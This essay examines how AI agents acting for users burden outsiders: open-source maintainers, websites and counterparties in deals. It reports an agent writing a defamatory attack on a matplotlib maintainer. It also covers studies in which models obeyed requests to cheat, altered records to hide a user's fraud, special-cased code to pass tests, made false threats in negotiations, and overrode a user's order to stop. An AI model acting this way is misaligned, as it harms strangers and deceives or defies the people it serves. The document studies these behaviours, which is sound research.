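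An agent that phones restaurants fits the wording of Article 50 well. Email is less clear. If the agent exchanges several messages with a painter on its own, the painter is probably interacting with an AI, but if a user has a chatbot draft one email, then reads and sends it, the painter is dealing with the user.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people into thinking they are dealing with a human, in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. A truthful request for a quote would not break it, even if the painter thought a human had written it. The law covers only online communication, so it doesn't apply to phone calls.

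Later that year, in a notice with the same title as its ruling, the FCC (2024) proposed that callers be required to disclose an AI voice at the start of every call. The changes from October 2026 that Wiley Rein describes concern other matters. Existing federal rules require a call in an artificial voice to begin by identifying the person or business responsible for it. So a restaurant in the US should be told who is responsible for the call, but may not be told that the caller is an AI. European restaurants should be told that they are speaking to an AI, though not necessarily who is using it.

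A groomer who knows that the caller is software can be brief without being rude to anyone, and one who knows who sent it can complain to the right place. The email Pike received made it very clear that it came from software. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", and a notice at the bottom warned that the system published its conversations by default. Knowing this must have made him angrier. It was easier to miss who was responsible for the email, although the signature mentioned the AI Village. Willison saw several people blame Anthropic, which made the model but had nothing to do with the experiment.

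Disclosure can also hurt some users. If restaurants routinely hang up on AI voices, a person who can't speak on the phone loses a convenient way to book a table. The FCC's 2024 proposal would have exempted people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent and identification rules when they called using AI voice technology, as long as the calls contained no advertising. The FCC predicted few such calls, mostly to friends and family who would be expecting them. A restaurant is less likely to expect the call, so if it turns AI callers away, it should at least take bookings by text or online.

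## Open-source projects and websites: agents using shared time and capacity

Volunteers on open-source projects can spend hours checking a proposed change to the software. These projects publish their code for anyone to use and modify, and they invite changes from strangers. On GitHub, a stranger proposes a change by opening a pull request, which is a set of edits with an explanation. A maintainer, someone who looks after the project, then reviews the edits and either merges them into the code or closes the request.

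In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request offering a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because matplotlib's policy required a human behind any new code who could show that they understood it. The project had adopted the policy to cope with a surge of poor AI-generated contributions.

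The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. It had looked up his past contributions and personal information, and it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that some of the article's facts were made up. The agent later apologized and went on submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its article rather than his account. The news site Ars Technica published a story containing quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him, then withdrew it.

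The agent had also taken a task that Matplotlib's maintainers had labeled "good first issue", which marks easy problems for new programmers to practice on. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible speedup than he would have needed to fix it himself. The extra time is worthwhile if a beginner learns from the exercise and comes back, but it is wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged a beginner's version either. A beginner would still have learned from writing it.

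### An operator who didn't want to be asked

The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The only real rule in the file was not to be an asshole or leak private information.

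The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the agent's GitHub activity, which shows that the article came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work, day and night. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about whether the operator was involved, since one short message could have started the attack.

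A confirmation prompt would have been useless here, because the operator had already declined to be consulted. The maintainers had already given their answer in the project's policy. That policy protected the code, because nobody can merge a change into matplotlib without a maintainer's agreement. But it gave Shambaugh no control over how the agent used his name, and he had nobody to complain to while the operator stayed hidden. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable, make their operators liable, and require platforms to enforce both.

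### Seconds to write, hours to review

Attacks like this are rare, but every maintainer has a queue of pull requests to review. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* explains that software can now generate a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one takes as long as before. The number of pull requests merged on GitHub each month rose from about 25 million in January 2023 to more than 90 million by June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Somebody accepted each of those requests, so much of the growth must be work that people wanted.

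Some pull requests are much harder to handle than others. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 33,707 pull requests by agents, of which 28.3% merged almost at once. When a request needed discussion, agents tended to abandon it after a reviewer gave subjective feedback, so the reviewer had spent time on advice that nobody used.

AI-generated code also takes slightly more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. If an ordinary review takes an hour, that adds perhaps seven minutes. But if a project receives three times as many requests, each hour of review becomes three. The number of requests therefore probably matters much more than the difficulty of each review. Many AI-generated requests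 get no review at all, but other contributors still wait longer in the same queue.

### curl: from invented bugs to too many real ones

The best figures on this come from curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations. In 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid over 90,000 dollars for 81 genuine ones. But curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated text, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

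Curl's bounty gave people a reason to send reports that were probably wrong. With an average reward of about $1,100, a report with a 1% chance of being right is worth about $11 to the sender. If an AI can write it for $1, sending it is profitable, even if three volunteers each lose an hour showing that the bug doesn't exist. In Pigou's terms, curl was subsidizing an activity that had started to do harm.

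Stenberg first tried milder remedies. He added a form requiring people to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to the Linux news site LWN. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree, but curl ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

The worthless reports then nearly disappeared, but useful ones took their place. In April, curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The change may be due to better AI models as well as the end of the bounty, since developers on more than two dozen other projects had noticed the same trend. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said his wife had raised concerns about his working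 hours for the first time.

In mid-2025, curl's maintainers received about two vulnerability reports a week, of which one in twenty was genuine, so they learned of a real vulnerability roughly every ten weeks. At the 2026 rates, they learned of about one a week. This is a large benefit to curl's users, but the work falls on a handful of maintainers. Each report takes them hours or even days, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). During one stretch in October, about ten reports arrived every day, which would take 30 hours of work per day even at three hours each.

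Some people told Stenberg to ignore anything an AI had helped to write. He explained in *ignore the slop* (2026) that he refused because by then every report involved AI and the flaws were often real, so ignoring them would leave users exposed. Instead, curl began handling all but its most serious vulnerabilities in public from October 26, so that more people could share the work. Stenberg acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the minor ones. The change has therefore moved a little of the burden from the maintainers to curl's users, most of whom don't know they use it.

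A project can receive more reports than it can manage even when it has asked for them. A curl maintainer signed the project up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, and on November 5 the service sent a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of them low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, didn't blame Anthropic, since curl had asked for the scan and someone else would probably have found the same flaws. Many of the findings included a way to reproduce the problem and a suggested fix, which most reports to curl lack. This extra work by the sender makes each report easier to handle. Sending the findings a few at a time might also have helped.

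### Limits, bans and vouching

Since February 2026, GitHub has let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from people it has already given access (collaborators), according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). By June, a project could also limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Requests from a person's agent count toward that person's limit, and the project can exempt people it trusts. In October, curl set its limit at two, whether or not the contributor uses AI. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had made.

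A limit of this kind rations requests without charging a fee. A contributor with ten possible changes must pick the best two, and so does some of the sorting that a maintainer would otherwise do. The limit does not stop an agent that sends one request to each of 500 projects, and GitHub is still looking for a remedy for that.

Other projects regulate how people use AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) gives examples that range from requiring people to disclose AI use to banning it completely.

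| Project | What it asks of contributors |
|---|---|
| freqtrade | Disclose any use of generative AI |
| typescript-eslint | Write the description yourself, even if AI helped with the code |
| pip-tools | Do not submit requests automatically |
| transformers | Do not use generative AI for a first contribution |
| click | Do not use generative AI at all |

The game engine Godot adopted some of the strictest rules in June 2026. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) bans autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code, and requires people to disclose smaller uses of AI. Contributors must also write their own messages, though they may use machine translation. The foundation worries mainly about its volunteers, who put up with tedious reviewing partly because the person they are teaching may one day become a reviewer, whereas an agent will not. Indie Tooling's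 *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026) reports that GameMaker, another game engine, announced in December that it would adopt Godot's rules.

Under Vouch, a system by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, a person can't contribute to a project until someone the project trusts has vouched for them, whether or not they use AI. The project can also "denounce" bad contributors to block them. Hashimoto lets each project decide whom to trust and why, according to Willison (2026). The project therefore consents in advance to a person rather than to each contribution. Reading a newcomer's short introduction might take a maintainer two minutes, compared with an hour for a review, but agents can write introductions too.

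### What the gates keep out

GitHub concedes that restrictions can fall hardest on honest people making their first contribution. A student who knows nobody in a project has no one to vouch for them. Discouraging beginners also leaves a project with fewer maintainers later, a harm that may take years to show. Godot tries to avoid this by letting newcomers fix bugs and write documentation, but they need permission to add new features until they have more than three merged pull requests.

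Gates also exclude useful work by agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents with similar human ones from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. Across all five agents, the odds that new code contained a warning sign of a security problem were 37% lower than for human code. Newer agents are presumably better. But a project's own developers may have requested many of these changes, which is different from a stranger's agent submitting changes unasked.

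MJ Rathbun's article made a similar argument, in a hostile way, that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. But a maintainer can't find out whether a request is good without spending the time that the gate is meant to save. Software could help by sorting requests. The model in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort* uses simple clues, such as the size of a change and the types of files, to predict which requests will take the most effort to review. By flagging a fifth of all requests, it catches 69% of the high-effort ones. If 200 of 1,000 requests are high-effort, the model flags 138 of them along with 62 easy ones. Projects should therefore use it to decide which requests wait longer, but probably not which ones to reject.

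Limiting outside contributions also doesn't settle whom to trust. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that the malicious code in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts the projects already trusted. More reviewers would help with both problems. Companies that build products on free software could pay for some, which seems fairer than asking the same few volunteers to review faster.

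### robots.txt and the page a user asked for

Agents also draw on the capacity of the websites they read. Site owners have used robots.txt files since 1994 to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. A site that wants a program called ExampleBot to stay out of its search pages, which are costly to produce, would write:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /search
```

A compliant program reads a website's robots.txt file first and skips the pages it disallows, but compliance is voluntary. The internet standard that codified the format in 2022 states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

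AI companies mostly promise to obey robots.txt when they collect pages for training or for a search index, but several do not extend that promise to pages a user requests. OpenAI says in documentation revised in December 2025 that users initiate the visits of its ChatGPT-User program, so "robots.txt rules may not apply". Perplexity gives the same reason for Perplexity-User, which "generally ignores robots.txt rules". Anthropic, however, lets site owners use robots.txt to block its equivalent, Claude-User.

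The argument for an exemption is that a browser doesn't consult robots.txt, so an agent that opens the same page for the same user shouldn't have to either. Pattison and colleagues make a similar case for shopping agents. In August 2025, the network company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its visits to sites that had blocked it. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused visits on behalf of users with crawling, the systematic collection of pages.

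Martijn Koster, who proposed robots.txt, said a browser is not a robot because a human operates it and it doesn't automatically fetch linked pages. Both reasons apply to an agent that opens one article at a user's request. Only the first applies if the agent follows links through 300 pages to answer one question, and the server then does as much work as it would for a crawler. A sensible rule would let agents open the page a user named but require them to obey robots.txt when they choose further pages themselves. Site owners could help by using robots.txt to protect pages that take a lot of work to serve, rather than to keep agents out altogether.

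### What automated visits cost Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Such programs accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, an automated page view was roughly three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a human one.

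Wikipedia saves money by keeping copies of popular pages, which are what most people read, in data centers near its readers. Programs that crawl the whole site also request obscure pages, which the central servers have to supply at greater cost. This leaves less capacity for sudden increases in human traffic. When former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of one of his debates, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour.

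Most of this seems to come from crawlers that collect material in bulk, but the figures don't show how much comes from agents doing a task for a user. An agent that looks up one popular article costs Wikimedia about as much as a person does, while one that checks every source in forty obscure articles behaves more like a crawler.

In October 2025, Wikimedia also reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024, a drop it found after improving its detection of programs that pose as people. It blamed this partly on search engines that use AI to answer questions directly. Wikipedia depends on readers who become editors or donors, but a person whose agent summarizes an article never sees the "edit" button or the appeal for money, and limiting server load would not change that.

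### Whether a website can tell that an agent is visiting

A site can only apply special rules to agents it recognizes. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published by academic researchers in February 2026, covered 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI. Seven had published stable names and network addresses that a site could use to verify them, and six used names that look like an ordinary Chrome browser's. Some agents may disclose that they are AI even though their makers don't document it, so 21 is an upper limit on the number that don't, but site owners have only the documentation to go by.

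A name is easy to fake, and addresses change. Cryptographic signatures are more reliable. The agent signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key, as happens with ChatGPT agent. The site can then see which company's agent is visiting and limit its traffic without identifying the user. Signatures would not have identified MJ Rathbun, whose operator ran free software on a private machine. A project could accept only signed agents, but a program posing as a human would still get in.

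### Charging for visits

Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl" in July 2025. A site owner sets a price per request. When a registered crawler requests a page, Cloudflare responds with the code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. The crawler can repeat its request with an offer to pay, and Cloudflare then delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the site. The payment standard x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched that year, uses the same code to let agents make small payments themselves.

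Such charges suit server capacity well. At a hundredth of a cent per page, as in the kettle example, a user would hardly notice the charge, but a company whose agents load a billion pages would owe 100,000 dollars and have a good reason to keep copies. A site could also charge far more than its costs. It would then be selling the content, at a price poorer users might not be able to afford. Wikimedia avoids this by keeping its articles free and selling faster, more convenient access to companies that need them in bulk. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers.

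Some open-source projects instead use Anubis, a free tool that makes each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it shows the page. Solving one puzzle takes a moment, but solving a million takes a lot of computing power. When the desktop software project GNOME tried Anubis, only about 3% of some 81,000 requests in two and a half hours got through. However, the computation produces nothing useful, and it is hardest on people with old phones.

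Charging for a maintainer's time is harder because there is so much more of it to pay for. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging agents $100 per pull request. That might be about right for a long review, and few careless operators would pay it. But a student who had fixed a real bug with an agent's help couldn't pay it either, unless the project refunded the fee for good work. Another reader worried that a determined agent might extort the fee from someone.

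### Who can speak for a shared resource

No single person owns matplotlib's reviewing time or Wikipedia's spare capacity, so an agent has no obvious person to ask. Asking every volunteer would take more of their time than most pull requests do. Someone therefore has to answer on the group's behalf in advance, in a form that software can read.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how farmers, fishers and villagers share water, fish and pasture. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that many groups manage such resources for generations without private ownership or government control. In the lasting cases, it was clear who could use the resource, users had a say in the rules and monitored each other, and penalties started small. Open-source projects already do much of this. Godot's board and maintainers discussed their policy for months, and curl's security team agreed on its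 new procedure. An agent with a disposable account undermines this kind of management, because the group can't tell who is using the resource and a small penalty doesn't deter an operator who can replace the account.

The people who speak for a resource also have their own interests. Maintainers know how much work reviewing takes, but they may undervalue newcomers they have never met. Wikimedia pays for the servers, while volunteers write the articles, often hoping their work will spread as widely as possible, including through AI. Only GitHub can see one agent writing to 500 projects, but it also sells a coding agent, Copilot. It leaves most of its limits for each project to switch on, so projects can choose what suits them. But only GitHub can limit an agent that sends one request to every project.

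## Experiments in which someone else pays for what the agent does

The gym incident involved one agent and one user, so it is little evidence of how often people would approve a step that leaves a stranger worse off. Experiments can measure this because researchers can change how people instruct an agent while keeping the temptation the same. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave about 2,500 people in the United States a chance to cheat for money, either by themselves or through an agent.

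### Ten rolls of a die

In the simpler of two tasks, participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the numbers. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in cents, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. A participant who reported ten sixes therefore earned 60 cents instead of 35, and the researchers paid the difference. Köbis told Scientific American that people in these tasks face "a temptation to break a rule for profit".

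In the first experiment, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program in one of three ways.

| Method | What an honest participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No program | Reported each number as it came up | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program to report a 1 as a 1, a 2 as a 2, and so on | About 75% |
| Examples | Trained the program on records in which every report matched the roll | About 50% |
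| A goal | Set a dial to "maximize accuracy" rather than toward "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to use the program. About half of them did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating feel less bad. A participant who writes "if I roll a 1, report a 6" has spelled out a lie, whereas one who turns a dial toward profit leaves the misreporting to the program. The 15% may make people look worse than they are, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A participant who picked a setting at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

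People usually give consumer agents a goal, such as a place in a Pilates class. A confirmation prompt shows them the specific act, so it might have some of the same effect as writing a rule. A user who would ask for "the best result" may hesitate to approve "report a 6 instead of a 1". The experiments didn't test this, and it could work only where users recognize the act as wrong, whereas sending a hundred polite requests for quotes doesn't feel like cheating.

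### When the agent can refuse

The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for an AI model. In about a quarter of the instructions, people asked for some cheating, and this share did not differ clearly between the human agent and the AI model.

The human agents, however, were much less willing to cheat than the AI models. They carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating across the two tasks, even though they earned a bonus for reporting what the writer of the request wanted and so lost money by refusing. On the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. A human assistant has to agree before anyone gets cheated, but with these models the user's decision was usually enough.

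In the other task, the loss fell on a more sympathetic victim, the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned a dollar and declared nothing kept the whole dollar, and the Red Cross lost 35 cents. The 695 people in the analysis wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of the income on average, and AI agents 82.9%. If every agent had obeyed, the Red Cross would have lost about $5.25 for every $100 earned when the agent was human and $6.00 when it was an AI. This difference is small, but the agents' willingness to refuse again mattered more, because the models obeyed about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, well above the human rate. Participants rated their support for the Red Cross at 5.7 out of 7 on average.

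### Which warnings worked

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models more honest with three different warnings. They either told the models in general terms that dishonesty is wrong, told them that misreporting the die roll or the income is dishonest, or flatly prohibited misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which a company writes and users don't see, or at the end of the user's instructions.

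On the die rolls, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it received. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions. Putting the prohibition there also worked best in the tax task, though other warnings in the same place worked fairly well too, except with Llama.

A user who wants to cheat won't add such a warning, but a company could add it automatically. The company would have to know beforehand what to prohibit, which is easy for tax returns but hard for a general assistant. Before April 2026, few people would have thought of writing "do not cancel another member's place on the waiting list". Köbis and colleagues also suggest avoiding controls that let users claim not to know how a machine will reach their goal, and always giving people the option of doing the task themselves. After trying both delegating the task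 and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves next time.

These experiments used real people and real money, which is rare in research on agents, but the sums were tiny and nobody had to face the person who lost out. Users might be more considerate toward a neighbor, or greedier when thousands of dollars are at stake. Delegation doesn't always hurt the other person. In the economic games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, an index of players' payoffs was 0.71 when they couldn't tell whether they faced a person or an AI model, and 0.69 when they knew it was a person.

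### Newer models and other people's money

Nobody appears to have repeated the die-roll or tax tasks with 2026 models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest test, a fictional fraud. Marcus, who is closing his startup, has moved $35,000 of the company's money to his personal account. He asks an agent on his laptop to notify the investors of their final payment and then "clean up" the records. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. In 119 of the 260 runs (46%), the agent created or altered a company record in a way that could hide evidence against Marcus.

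*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured cheating on coding tasks in some of the same models. The agents usually cheated by writing a special case into the code so that it would pass a test, and this harmed no outsider.

| Model | Tampered with Marcus's records | Cheated on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 70% |
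| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 100% |

The Claude models often cheated on code but rarely helped Marcus, so a model's record on one kind of dishonesty doesn't reliably predict its record on another. Models may be more willing to act dishonestly when the harm is less serious. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused to suppress evidence of fraud and violence for a company, although it had readily cheated at dice for a few cents. This would put painters and people on waiting lists at greater risk, because their losses are small.

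The rates can also change quickly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, cheated on 70% of the coding tasks, while Claude Opus 5, released in July, cheated on 1.7%. A model's answers about what it would do don't reliably predict its behavior. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 83 of 120 coding episodes, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026).

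Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for situations in which models would fail, so the 46% figure is weak evidence of how often real agents help with fraud. They also warn against ranking models on 20 runs each. Two of the five researchers work for Anthropic. In some runs, GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and warned the investors from Marcus's own laptop after he had told it to stop. That protects investors if the agent is right about the fraud, but it could seriously harm an innocent user. The researchers would prefer the agent to refuse any further help.

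### Fair bargains: Anthropic's office market

A counterparty can also lose money without anyone cheating. A seller who accepts $38 for a bicycle that could have fetched $65 loses $27 to the buyer. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured gaps like this among 69 of the company's employees, who told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and received $100 each to spend. Their agents bargained for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

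The company ran three more copies of the market at the same time, in which the deals didn't count. In two of these, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are substantial, since the average price was about $20. The bicycle example was real. Opus sold the bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

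The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. They could compare the results of all four markets, although they didn't know which model had produced which. An ordinary user sees only one result and would have even less reason to suspect a weaker agent. A confirmation prompt probably wouldn't have helped, because $38 looks acceptable to someone who doesn't know that $65 was possible.

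Nobody lost money to a stronger agent, because Opus represented everyone in the market that counted. The participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and they might have bargained harder with strangers. The price gap is a transfer within a deal that both sides' agents accepted, so it is a question of fairness between the two sides, not a cost to outsiders.

One agent made up a detail, telling another that it had been busy "moving into my new place". This did no harm because the two were arranging a day out with a dog, but making up something similar about a bicycle's brakes would have been deception.

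### Deals that the user approves

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's involvement makes an agent treat the other side better. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, over things like the price of a used car. In some, the agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult the user, played by another AI model, and needed the user's consent to the final deal.

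Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. When price was the only issue, that extra money came from the other side. Hard bargaining is fair enough, but agents with a user were also about twice as likely to mislead or otherwise mistreat the other side. For example, one threatened to turn to other buyers when there were none. This behavior wasn't linked to better results for the user, and it continued even when the user sent only neutral stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

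The user could see the terms of the deal but not the messages between the agents, so a consenting user could not have noticed the false threat. Showing the messages would let the user object, though few people would read a long exchange about a used car. The users were simulated, and real ones might behave differently. Another AI model judged the agents' conduct, and some of what it counted against them was probably a mistake on their part, such as misstating how much an offer had risen.

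### Selling the same tablet twice

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents. The agents had instructions to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully, but all five models tested sometimes promised one item to several buyers. One agent promised its only tablet to two people. Adding sales targets and deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107, although the new instructions didn't tell the agents to break promises. A user who says "sell this by Friday" might have the same effect without meaning to.

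In another version, the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders. The share of agreed sales that went through with a missing or misdescribed item rose from 15% to 33%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 14% to 55%, but for the newer GPT-5.5 only from 13% to 16%. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from sales of goods the sellers never had.

Buyers could inspect an item when they met the seller, but the simulation only repeated the quality stated in the listing. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated earnings, assuming that an inspection would reveal the problem and the buyer would walk away. Agents with orders to cheat then earned $18.18 a week, compared with $17.65 for those with ordinary instructions. Inspection thus lets buyers refuse a bad item, which removes nearly all the profit from cheating. The buyer still wastes a trip, however, and inspection comes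 too late for a buyer whose goods arrive by post.

### Restaurants that reply too slowly

Some losses fall on businesses that never get a deal. Microsoft's Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with an agent for each. A customer might want certain dishes and outdoor seating. The researchers calculated the customer's gain from a purchase as

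$$U = V\times F - P$$

Here P is the price, F is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and V is what a suitable order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price. If the average order costs $20, a suitable restaurant that charges $18 leaves the customer $22 better off, and one at the same price without the outdoor seating leaves the customer $18 worse off.

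GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain for customers when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses. But every model tended to take the first proposal that arrived, and a quick reply gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as good quality. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

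A better restaurant loses the sale if it answers second. The customer also gets a worse deal, but may approve the order without knowing that a better offer was coming. Businesses would then have a reason to spend money on faster replies rather than better food, just as gym members would have a reason to spend it on faster booking agents. The agent could avoid this by waiting a minute and comparing all the offers it received.

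The formula counts only customers' gains, so it leaves out what the slower restaurant loses, though the faster one gains much of that. The customers and businesses were invented and the models are from 2025, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a real market today.

### Harm that the user doesn't mention

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old folder, and a note on the screen says that a colleague still needs it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents with hazards that appeared only on the screen. One group of models carried out the harmful action in 71% to 92% of cases when they acted without reasoning, and in 18% to 52% when they reasoned first. When the user's instructions included one sentence about the hazard, the rate fell to between 1% and 22% for all the general-purpose models, but users can't give that warning if they haven't noticed the hazard.

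This suggests that the models could recognize the harm but often ignored it unless the user brought it up. This fits Köbis and colleagues' finding that a specific warning worked best at the end of the user's instructions. Outsiders are at a disadvantage because users have more reason to mention dangers to themselves than dangers to others. An agent could perhaps compensate by listing who else an action might affect and adding the list to its own instructions. The *SEAM* figures cover harmful actions in general, so the rate for harm to outsiders could be higher or lower.

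Proprietary models did much less harm in the same test, but three of the five completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks. Low harm alone doesn't show that a model is useful as an agent, because a model that does nothing would also never delete a colleague's folder.

Commercial tests, such as OpenAI's test of confirmation prompts, tend to measure harm from the user's point of view. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) evaluated Fo, an assistant made by their own company, Wajo AI. They define trust as nothing happening that the user did not agree to. Fo met this standard in 94% of runs that contained a trap, compared with 59% to 75% for three models with only basic instructions.

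Some of Fo's safeguards also help outsiders. They usually removed private details, such as a relative's diagnosis, before a message was sent, and they held back an email to a landlord whom the user had only been complaining about. But the definition excludes any burden on outsiders that the user has approved. The simulated businesses in this test have their own inboxes and phone lines, so the researchers could also measure how much of each business's time an errand takes.

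## A failed will and the duties agents owe to outsiders in law

John Maroevich wanted his sister, Vinka Biakanja, to inherit everything he owned. He went for a will to Thomas Irving, a notary public who had prepared his tax returns for several years but was not a lawyer. Maroevich signed the will in front of Irving, and Irving added his seal. Two witnesses signed it later, but neither had seen Maroevich sign, and they did not sign in each other's presence. The will therefore failed after his death, and Biakanja received only an eighth of the estate. A lawyer for Maroevich's stepson testified that Irving had told him to go back to his law books, because anybody knew that a will with a notary's seal needed no witnesses.

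Biakanja had never been Irving's client, but she sued him for the missing seven-eighths and won. Courts had traditionally let people sue over careless work only if they were parties to the contract for it. In 1895, California's highest court had used this rule to protect a lawyer who botched a will. By 1958 the rule had many exceptions. A buyer who overpaid for beans could sue the public weigher whom the seller had hired, and a person who missed a job because a telegram never arrived could sue the telegraph company. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), Chief Justice Phil Gibson of the Supreme Court of California listed six factors for courts to balance when deciding whether a careless person must pay an outsider.

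To see how the factors might apply to an AI agent, suppose a user wants a room in a full hotel. The agent finds that the booking software lets it cancel other guests' reservations, a flaw like the one at the Australian gym. It cancels a stranger's reservation and books the room for the user, and the stranger has to pay $90 more to stay elsewhere.

| Factor | The will | The hotel room |
|---|---|---|
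| How far the transaction was meant to affect the outsider | Its whole purpose was to leave her the estate | The user wanted a room and had no plans for the stranger |
| Whether the harm was foreseeable | The will named her, so Irving knew who would lose | Obvious to anyone who saw the cancellation, but perhaps not to a user who asked only for a room |
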